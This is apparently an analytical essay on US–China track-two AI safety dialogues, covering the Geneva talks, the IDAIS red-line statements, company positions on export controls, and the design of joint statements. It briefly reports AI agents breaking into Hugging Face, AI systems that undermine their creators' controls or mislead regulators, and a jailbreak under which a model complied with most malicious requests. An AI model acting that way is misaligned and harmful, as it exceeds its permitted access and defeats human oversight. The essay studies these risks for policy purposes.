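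This made the two delegations quite different. A Tsinghua professor might take an idea to a ministry but could not change how ByteDance trains its models. The Americans met no one from the Chinese companies they compete with.

Salman Shaikh, who founded the group, said the main aim was to underscore the "vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" of widely deployed AI models (The Virginia Star, *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, 2024). That aim is close to exchanging perceptions, but participants also discussed policy proposals. One said later meetings would focus on scientific and technical proposals for making AI systems respect each society's laws and norms.

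Firstpost reports that the talks contributed to two official meetings, the UN Security Council's session on AI in July 2023 and the British government's AI summit that November. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports only that participants exchanged opinions on proposals that were also discussed at those meetings. In that case, the ideas may have come from the official meetings. The October talks came before the British summit, but the first Geneva meeting was in the same month as the Security Council session, and neither outlet gives the day of the Geneva meeting. No attendee has publicly named a proposal that went from Geneva to either official meeting.

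The outlets also disagree about the governments' role. Firstpost says American, British and Chinese officials supported the meetings, while Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* says only that the organisers had briefed them. The organisers could have passed on ideas in a briefing, but that doesn't mean anyone in government wanted those ideas.

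OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua all declined to comment, and no employee of the three companies appears to have published an account of what happened in Geneva. The Financial Times quoted Shaikh by name and participants anonymously. Jack Clark of Anthropic described what he took away from The Curve, but that was a conference with recorded talks. The remaining evidence is what the companies said and did before and after Geneva.

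### Company positions from 2023 to 2026

The companies were open to contact with China before the first meeting. In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in Beijing that China should play a key role in shaping AI safeguards, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). Someone from Anthropic spoke at the same conference, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*. This openness may have led the companies to attend the Geneva talks, so the talks can't easily be credited with causing it.

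OpenAI and Anthropic were also already making safety commitments, including voluntary ones to the White House in July 2023. In September, between the two Geneva meetings, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to how dangerous a model's abilities are. Such a policy probably takes more than two months to write, so work on it probably began before the first meeting.

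Anthropic already wanted limits on exports to China. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), given to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July, Anthropic's chief executive presented the company as one that tries to lead by example on safety. Fox News reported that he also asked the government to restrict exports of equipment used to develop AI so that the United States could keep its lead.

Amodei made the case for export controls more strongly in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. He argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made the controls even more important. He told ChinaTalk that he had long thought the United States must stay ahead of China but was talking about it for the first time. However, he had said much the same in public Senate testimony 18 months earlier, which is a reason to be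 careful with people's recollections of when they formed a view.

Amodei regards export controls as a safety measure. He reasons that if the United States and China are level, neither can risk slowing down, but a country two years ahead could use six months of its lead to make its systems safe. He was "relatively skeptical" about cooperating with China, though he thought the United States should try. He said a treaty might make things 10 per cent safer, which would be worth having.

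Anthropic then accepted a commercial cost for this position. In September 2025 it was restricting the supply of its models to Chinese companies and their subsidiaries, business worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). That December, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough to extend the American lead. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to catch Chinese competitors that trained models on the output of American ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

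Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper on competition with China, on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's state visit to the country, as The Information noted. The paper describes one future in which the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls, curbed distillation and built a lead of 12 to 24 months, and another in which Chinese companies have almost caught up. Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts "when possible" and expects it to go best when the American lead is large.

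In the paper, Anthropic accepts that more and more Chinese researchers worry about AI safety, as dialogue participants often report, but argues that this concern has not yet changed what their companies do. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results of safety tests. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. A company can therefore believe that Chinese experts are sincere and still want to keep chips from Chinese companies.

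| Subject | 2023 | Early 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI development | Little point yet, as Amodei later recalled | Evidence too weak to make rival powers pause | Companies must slow down |
| Cooperating with China on safety | Anthropic speaker at a Beijing conference | Doubtful, but worth trying | Worth trying, though a global agreement to slow down is unlikely |
| Chip exports to China | Limit them | Tighten the limits | Keep the limits and close the gaps |

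A dialogue with Chinese experts would be most likely to affect the second row, which changed least. The large change in the first row came almost three years after the last Geneva meeting.

### The call to slow down

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with the same access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

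Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

The essay also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese officials and newspapers responded to both proposals together. The foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global rule-making (NDTV Profit, *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*). Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026) concluded that the companies wanted to keep their dominance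 of the market, and noted that they were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. In December a group of Chinese AI experts also rejected the calls, arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety measures (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

It is hard to know how Beijing would have received a slowdown proposal that left chips out. A Chinese scientist who shared Amodei's fears could not easily have endorsed an essay that asked for her laboratory to get less computing power. Amodei kept that demand in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which welcomed the new incident channel with China in November and again combined coordination on safety with "holding the line on export controls".

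The disagreement is partly about whether an American lead makes talks easier. Anthropic thinks it does, and Bessent said in May that the United States could hold AI talks because it was the "undisputed leader". George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that China sees the wish to widen the American lead as the main problem. Americans may feel safe enough to talk only when they are ahead, while the Chinese may see little point in talking with people who hope to keep them behind.

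### What else could have moved the companies

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in 2026. AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not cite Geneva or any other dialogue as a reason. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

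His reasons are more believable because he had described something similar beforehand. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that a "truly convincing demonstration" of imminent danger might change how the United States and China behaved, and that safety advocates should make finding such evidence their first task. The break-in fell short of that, since nobody was hurt, but it was a demonstration rather than an argument. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project had asked for the same kind of evidence.

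A chief executive may still leave something out of their published reasons. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might help or hurt the sale. Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks" (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Someone who had been in Geneva might have spoken up in those discussions without anyone outside the company knowing.

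Companies not reported to have taken part in the Geneva talks offer a rough comparison. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which attended, therefore moved in the same direction as the leaders of DeepMind and xAI, which are not among the reported participants. Four companies are too few to prove much, and DeepMind had at least received a briefing, but if attending had strongly affected companies' positions, one would expect some difference between the two groups.

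The talks were also a small part of the companies' work. A few scientists and policy staff attended two meetings, while executives decided what the companies would say about China. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei explained his doubts about cooperation by referring to American officials' attempts to discuss safety with China. He said he had not been there himself but understood that the Chinese had shown little interest. He did not mention that his own staff had met Chinese experts twice. He may have been keeping a confidence, or whatever his staff told him may have made less of an impression than the second-hand report of the official talks.

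### What employees can say and do

Organisers want company staff in these talks because they know things that retired generals and professors do not, but their employers want them to keep most of it to themselves. Guest and Williams write that participants might reveal how capable their side's systems are, either on purpose to build trust or by accident, for example by explaining which areas of research are getting investment.

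Safety research can be a sensitive subject too, because a technique for making a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. Guest and Williams note that research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers build ones that handle longer texts. They recommend subjects such as lessons from testing models before release, outside audits, and "red teaming", in which people attack a model to find its faults. Company staff can discuss these fairly freely, partly because much of the information is already public. The restrictions affect what employees say more than what they hear, so an engineer from OpenAI might learn more from a dialogue than she can share.

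An engineer who changes her mind does not by itself change her company's position. A former official at a think tank can publish an article supporting an emergency channel the week she gets home, but the engineer would usually need permission and would have to argue her case inside the company first. The engineer could also change her own work, as a few of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 said they had.

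An employee whose views change could also leave the company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned widely that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alberto thinks his resignation made worries about safety mainstream, and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* said Amodei's essay echoed his concerns. Nothing connects Coxon's decision to a private dialogue. But a researcher who counted only what current employees say in public would miss people like him and probably underestimate how much opinion inside a company had shifted.

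### Antitrust

Employees of rival companies also take a legal risk when they discuss slowing down, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown is an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Their claim resembles the complaint in Global Times, though the plaintiffs are American customers. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts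 about the issue. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance from regulators on what competing companies may discuss would probably help private dialogues more than one might expect. Staff from three such companies met in Geneva, and a lawyer would worry much less about them comparing methods for testing a model than about them discussing when to release the next one. Until regulators give that guidance, a cautious company will send fewer people, or send a lawyer with them.

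The Chatham House Rule is a promise among participants, so it does not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its employees' notes. The obvious precaution is to take no notes, which would make the companies' side of these meetings even harder to reconstruct than the governments'.

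## Dialogues that drafted joint statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) publish a statement after each meeting and name the people who signed it, whereas the companies that sent people to Geneva have kept quiet about doing so. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the series. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The group has met five times since October 2023, so a researcher can follow what the participants asked for, check what some of them thought beforehand and look for their wording in later policy.

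### Five meetings

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the statement in English and Chinese, with its 19 signatories, in the announcement *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted independent auditors to check developers, and any AI system that crossed an agreed "red line" to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. They asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

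In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and set out five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
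- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

To enforce this, the signatories proposed giving a country access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard.

The organisers have said little about how participants agree on a text. In Beijing, participants discussed technical and regulatory questions on the first day and ended the day with the statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' announcement, reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm" but doesn't name any of them. A day is little time to write such a text from scratch, so somebody probably arrived with a draft. Nobody has published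 one, so outsiders can't see what the participants took out.

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was mainly about emergencies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who signed its statement, asked "who are you going to call?" if a model started to improve itself, in a New York Times article reprinted by Portside. The signatories wanted each country to have an authority that could respond to AI incidents, and these authorities to agree on reporting and contingency plans. Developers would have to submit a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration that a system is safe, before releasing their most capable models.

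Two published versions of the Venice text set different targets for safety research funding. The copy archived as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for it to grow to a "significant fraction" of spending on AI research and development. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets the target at a third. Anyone could check whether a government had spent a third, but almost any sum could pass as a "significant fraction". Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, so he probably got his text from the participants. It is unclear which version came first.

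At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories warned that some AI systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that earlier statements had mostly placed the risks in the future. This comparison is not independent, because Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

The group held its fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that participants drafted and signed the declaration over three days. They predicted that people with very little capacity of their own would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on which capabilities would trigger testing and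 delay a model's release.

| Meeting | Main concern | Main demands | Money for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control in the coming decades | Registration, audits, shutdown at red lines | At least a third of developers' AI research budgets |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five forbidden abilities and actions | Red lines, enforced through market access | At least a third |
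| Venice, September 2024 | Severe incidents that could come at any time | Emergency plans, safety cases, ways to verify claims | "Significant fraction" or a third |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes control | Proof of safety, verifiable red lines | Investment in systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Testing, delayed release, limits on access | No fixed share |

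The signatories' sense of urgency grew between 2023 and 2026, but it could have grown without a dialogue, because AI improved quickly in those years. Anthropic also released Mythos in the same month as the London meeting.

The shift from loss of control to misuse also has several possible explanations. Terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, so a statement about them accuses neither. In Kimmel's poll, former negotiators and Track II participants also gave high ratings to talks on non-state actors and biological risks. The signatories may fear loss of control as much as before but have chosen the subject officials were most willing to hear about. In London, they did mention loss of control near the end, as one of the future risks.

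### What signatories believed before they came

Eleven of the 19 people who signed at Oxford signed again in Beijing, so many of the Beijing participants had already endorsed red lines five months earlier. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed in Beijing, had published a book about existential risk in 2020. Silicon UK quotes him as finding "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, but the agreement is less remarkable given who was invited.

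The best-known Chinese signatories had also taken relevant public positions before their first meeting. The account below draws mostly on Sheehan (2024), *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*.

| Signatory | Position before | First signed | Later acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, computer scientist | Raised AI safety in talks from about 2020 | Oxford, 2023 | Warned in July 2024 that humans would "be eliminated" if they did nothing |
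| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Signed a statement on extinction risk in May 2023 | Oxford, 2023 | Directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing |
| Xue Lan, policy scholar and government adviser | Chaired the committee that in 2021 called for AI to stay under human control | Beijing, 2024 | Led a July 2024 report on AI safety as a global public good |
| Fu Ying, former vice foreign minister | Led work on principles for "controllable" AI in 2019 | Beijing, 2024 | Publicly presented China's new AI safety network in 2025 |

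None of the four needed the dialogues to convince them that AI could be dangerous. Xue and the dialogues' four founders had also co-written a paper in October 2023 that asked major technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. According to Sheehan, it came out shortly before the first dialogue, so the founders had already called in print for the one-third share demanded at Oxford.

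Some people in China who did not sign any of the first three statements were also concerned about AI. One of them, Wen Gao, who heads a major Chinese AI laboratory and has lectured the Communist Party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper warning that an "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic unless people took enough precautions.

The dialogues may still have affected people who were already worried. Yao spoke about safety more often and more urgently in 2023, although ChatGPT had also come out in the meantime. Singer and colleagues think seeing senior Chinese scientists in international forums and on international statements helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. If so, signing changed what other Chinese experts felt able to say, even if the signatories' own beliefs stayed the same. A survey of participants before and after each meeting would miss this effect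 on people who weren't there.

The people most likely to have changed their minds are those with no earlier public record on the subject, such as the company executives who signed in Beijing, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Sheehan reports nothing about Zhang's views before the meeting. But the executives' signatures alone show only that they accepted the text, or found it awkward to refuse in front of officials and foreign guests.

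### From the statements to China's safety network

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association during the Paris AI summit. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Yao, Xue and Fu helped build it. Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the launch with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, which Yao leads.

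The network's founding document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese, is worded very much like the dialogues' statements. In Venice the signatories had wanted to "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and then set "early-warning thresholds". Five months later the network proposed "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and "early warning thresholds", in the same order. In Beijing the signatories had said governments needed levers to "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The network's English version has "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", but the Chinese word for "proliferation" is closer to "distribution", so the Chinese version matches the Beijing wording even better.

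Two phrases are unlikely to match in the same order by chance. The match is stronger evidence of transfer than anything connecting private talks to the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. The obvious explanation is that Yao, Xue and Fu, who had all signed in Venice, or people working for them, reused language the three had already agreed on. That would not require anyone to change their mind. This explanation fits Haas and Adler's account of expert networks.

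The version of the document for foreign readers includes thresholds, but the Chinese version only asks for early warning about systems that could be catastrophic. This is less demanding, because a threshold is a measured level at which somebody must act, while a warning leaves the response open. The network's name similarly puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

The network also does much less than its British and American counterparts. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget for it, and wrote that it mainly represented China abroad instead of testing models. They thought the government backed it largely to have a voice in international discussions. At a conference in Shanghai the following month, an official from China's economic planning agency confirmed that the network had government support, according to Concordia AI.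 The founding document is therefore some evidence of what the Chinese government will let its experts propose, but much weaker evidence of what it will require of Chinese companies.

### What became of the red lines

Two months after Zhang Peng signed in Beijing, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges made at a summit in Seoul. The timing suggests that the dialogue influenced the company, but many Western companies signed the same pledges, and Zhipu may have wanted to appear alongside them. ByteDance and 01.AI, the other two companies in a similar position, did not join in Seoul. Li Hang of ByteDance had signed the red lines, but ByteDance was not among the three Chinese companies that had made the pledges by June 2025. 01.AI, whose founder had only met the scientists, joined during the Paris summit in 2025. In these few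 cases, attending the dialogue looks like a poor predictor of what a company would do.

China did not take part in the statement that governments signed in Seoul in May, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). If Chinese officials had been as enthusiastic about the red lines in March as the organisers reported, one might have expected them to support a similar text two months later. They may have liked the red lines but disliked the Seoul text for other reasons, or they may simply have been polite to eminent guests.

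Influence on technical work is more plausible. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks. Its red lines cover most of the Beijing list, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and deception. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. But the framework also resembles those that Western companies already had.

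Governments have been slower. In September 2025 another group of scientists and public figures urged them to have red lines in place by the end of 2026 (CGTN, 2025), which suggests the 2024 proposal had not succeeded. The US–China results announced in September 2026 include an incident channel and regular talks but no red line. The channel is closer to what the Venice signatories had asked for two years earlier. Their request came before Xiao's essay of September 2026, which makes it harder to credit any one dialogue with the idea.

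### Two other kinds of text

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese partner published a consensus agreement after their dialogue in Beijing in October 2025. The 16 Chinese and eight American delegates were mostly scholars, business people and former officials, and nobody on the delegate list worked for a company that builds leading AI models. The agreement covers semiconductors and wireless networks as well as AI.

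The delegates addressed their recommendations to the two governments. They proposed that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They asked for official AI safety talks focused on testing methods that work in both countries. They also wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a separate dialogue on loss of control, free from pressure in the wider relationship. On chips, they preferred permits for uses that don't affect national security to broad restrictions, a much softer position than Anthropic's.

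Seven months later, the two governments agreed to restart AI talks. But Trump and Xi had already met in South Korea on the last day of the dialogue, so the delegates were recommending more talks to governments that had started talking again. The agreement also mentions the trade negotiations then under way. One of the Chinese delegates, Xiao Qian, has since argued for cooperation in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, but as an organiser of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue she already supported it.

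Participants in the International AI Safety Report don't have to agree on policy. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts summarise the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work, without making policy recommendations. A disclaimer says the report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any individual who worked on it. The countries at the 2023 British summit commissioned the series. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

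The same people can take part in both kinds of project. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who signed demands for registration and red lines, were senior advisers on the first version of the Safety Report in 2024. Readers can't tell from their names on the report which policies they favour. That makes it easier for a government to nominate someone without committing itself. Contributors who disagree can also describe the disagreement instead of settling it. But officials who read the report still have to work out what to do.

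### Where drafting got in the way of candour

Samm Sacks told KPBS that she finds people more candid when no public consensus is expected, but participants in the International Dialogues know from the start that they will sign a joint statement. None of them has described holding back, and the organisers don't publish what participants said. The effects of drafting are visible only in the statements, most clearly in what the signatories left out.

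The Oxford statement called on governments to register open-source copies of powerful models. The Beijing statement also asks for registration, but neither it nor the Venice statement mentions open source. By Venice, Fu Ying and several Chinese executives had joined, and Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models. In February 2025, Fu argued publicly against Bengio that open models can be safer because outsiders can find their faults. The Venice statement, which both had signed five months earlier, doesn't mention their disagreement on this question, one of the main ones in AI policy.

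The drafters may have dropped open source for brevity, or because they were concentrating on other things. The subject came up again in London, where the signatories warned that nobody can recall an open model after release and proposed delaying some of these releases. Even so, a private discussion of why Fu and Bengio disagreed might have taught both governments more than a text the pair agreed on.

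The scientists' statements also avoid the subjects that divide the governments most. They don't discuss chip controls, and the London statement covers cyberattacks by non-state actors but not by the governments themselves, though each government also worries about the other's hackers. The National Committee's delegates, who were used to negotiating about trade, dealt with both subjects. The scientists had said in Venice that they wanted to keep safety separate from geopolitical rivalry. Keeping them separate makes agreement easier, but it leaves officials to deal with the hardest subjects alone.

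Vague wording is another way to get everyone to sign. The Beijing signatories ruled out systems able to carry out cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The statement doesn't define "serious", so signatories could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI's agents crossed the line when they broke into Hugging Face. The reference to AI systems that "unduly" increase their influence is vague in the same way. A regulator would need numbers or examples to apply either word.

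Employers and governments can affect who signs a joint statement and how they are listed. Karine Perset, who works on AI at the OECD, is the only person in CHAI's list of the Oxford signatories without a title or employer. She may have wanted to make clear that she wasn't speaking for an organisation that answers to its member governments. The published lists include signatories but not everyone who attended, so outsiders don't know how many participants refused to sign, or whether any did.

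### One statement, two languages

Joint statements by Americans and Chinese usually have an English and a Chinese version, and these can differ in meaning because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese officials often use it for national security or control of online content. The National Committee's delegates wrote in their agreement that the two countries use "safety" differently. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns Western researchers against assuming that the two sides' views are converging when they still differ in fundamental ways. Sheehan was a little more hopeful in an interview with the same organisation. He used to think that China and the West meant different things by "safety", but now sees an area where their scientists might mean the same thing.

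The dialogues' statements largely avoid the ambiguity of *anquan* by describing behaviour, since "copy itself" is much easier to translate than "safe". But the translations still differ in other ways. In the English version of the Oxford statement, developers "should" show to regulators' satisfaction that a model won't cross red lines, while in the Chinese version they "must" prove it to obtain regulators' approval. The Chinese wording sounds like a licensing requirement, which would be familiar to a Chinese official and alarming to many American ones.

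Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the official Chinese translation of the London statement beside the English. The English footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend and are able to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that breaks into foreign networks on a ministry's orders could be a non-state actor under the English definition, because it isn't part of the government, but not under the Chinese one, because the ministry authorised it. An American and a Chinese official could therefore both promise to act against non-state hackers and still disagree about whether the promise covers such a company.

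The figures don't match either. The English text puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese text has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a translator's mistake with little effect on policy, but nobody corrected it before Tsinghua published the two versions together, more than a month after the meeting. The drafters may not have compared the texts line by line, which would reveal differences like the one in the footnote.

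### The case for a text

These problems are also a reason to draft joint statements. American and Chinese participants could spend a weekend agreeing that non-state hackers are dangerous without noticing that they mean different people. Writing a definition in both languages puts the difference on paper, where anyone can find it. Rouhana made a similar point about older conflicts. In a good drafting session, the participants would find the difference themselves and either settle it or record it, as the National Committee's delegates did with "safety".

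A written statement can also be given to officials, who can reuse its wording. The scientists took the Beijing statement to Chinese officials the next day, and in Venice they gave their statement to visiting policymakers. The people who built China's safety network already had agreed wording available when they needed a founding document. If they had met only to exchange perceptions, they might have had the same ideas, but the network's English document would probably have been less precise.

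A joint statement also protects people at home, because they can show colleagues that others have taken the same position. In April 2026, Xue and Zeng appeared on a panel on existential risk that US Senator Bernie Sanders hosted and Chinese media covered, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. Experts with less standing might find it easier to speak up if they could point to a statement that Yao and Fu had signed.

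Drafting a joint statement makes most sense when participants already agree and want to be heard. The founders of the International Dialogues mostly did, so drafting probably reduced their candour less than it would among officials and strategists who distrust one another. A joint statement makes less sense when participants hold different views and the aim is to find out why.

### Separating the two jobs

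Organisers can keep both purposes if they pursue them at different times. In December 2024, Concordia AI and a Singaporean foundation held a closed workshop on testing AI, with more than 20 people from at least six countries. The published summary attributes nothing to individuals, and Concordia AI warns readers not to treat it as an endorsement by the participants. People could therefore speak without having to defend every sentence later, but officials who read the summary don't know how many participants supported any particular idea.

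Narrowing the subject of the text also makes agreement easier. More than 100 experts from 11 countries worked on the Singapore Consensus in 2025. It sets priorities for safety research, not regulation, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a research academy under a Chinese ministry. It seems unlikely that all three would let their staff endorse a demand for compulsory registration. But a company can support research on a problem for years and still oppose any rule about it.

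A dialogue on AI incidents could go further by separating discussion from drafting. Participants would spend the first two days under the Chatham House Rule without working towards a statement, following the Kelman rule that each side restates the other's fears. Volunteers, including at least one native speaker of each language, would then draft a statement and send it to all participants a few weeks later. Each participant could choose whether to sign, and the organisers would publish the signatures but not the attendance list.

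The drawback of the delay is that fewer people would sign. A participant who signs on the last afternoon can do so before anyone at home objects, but given three weeks, a Chinese professor may have to ask the university, and an engineer at an AI company will have to ask a lawyer. Each signature would mean more, because refusing would have been easy. A missing signature is still conspicuous, though, if everybody knows that a particular professor always attends, so signing is truly optional only when the group is large enough that nobody notices who didn't sign.

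Organisers could avoid some of this by holding an anonymous vote on each proposal instead of asking for one signature on the whole text. Suppose 25 participants vote on five proposals, which receive 25, 25, 24, 18 and 11 votes. A statement that everybody must accept would include only the first two. If organisers published all five counts, officials could see that the proposal with 18 votes has wide support without learning who opposed it.

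Holding the same ballot before the first session would also help researchers. If support for the fourth proposal rose from 12 votes to 18, at least six people changed their vote, but more may have, for example if eight moved in favour and two against. If each person's two ballots carried the same random code number, researchers could tell these cases apart, and the votes would stay anonymous as long as nobody kept a list of who had which number.

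Some researchers would do without a joint statement. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan calls modest and pragmatic. Singer and colleagues had described how something similar could work, with experts carrying ideas across the border and each country adopting them in its own form. After the Seoul pledges, for example, a Chinese industry body wrote its own version. The 17 companies that signed it included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, which had not made the Seoul pledges. By July 2025, 22 companies had signed.

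Participants in a dialogue designed for this purpose could talk freely, because they would not have to agree on joint wording. Each side would write its own rules afterwards in language its officials accept. Siddiqui and colleagues, who include a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, show how organisers could choose subjects without asking either side to concede anything. They compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Policy, particularly American policy, has changed since they collected the documents in April 2024, so the comparison would need repeating before each round.
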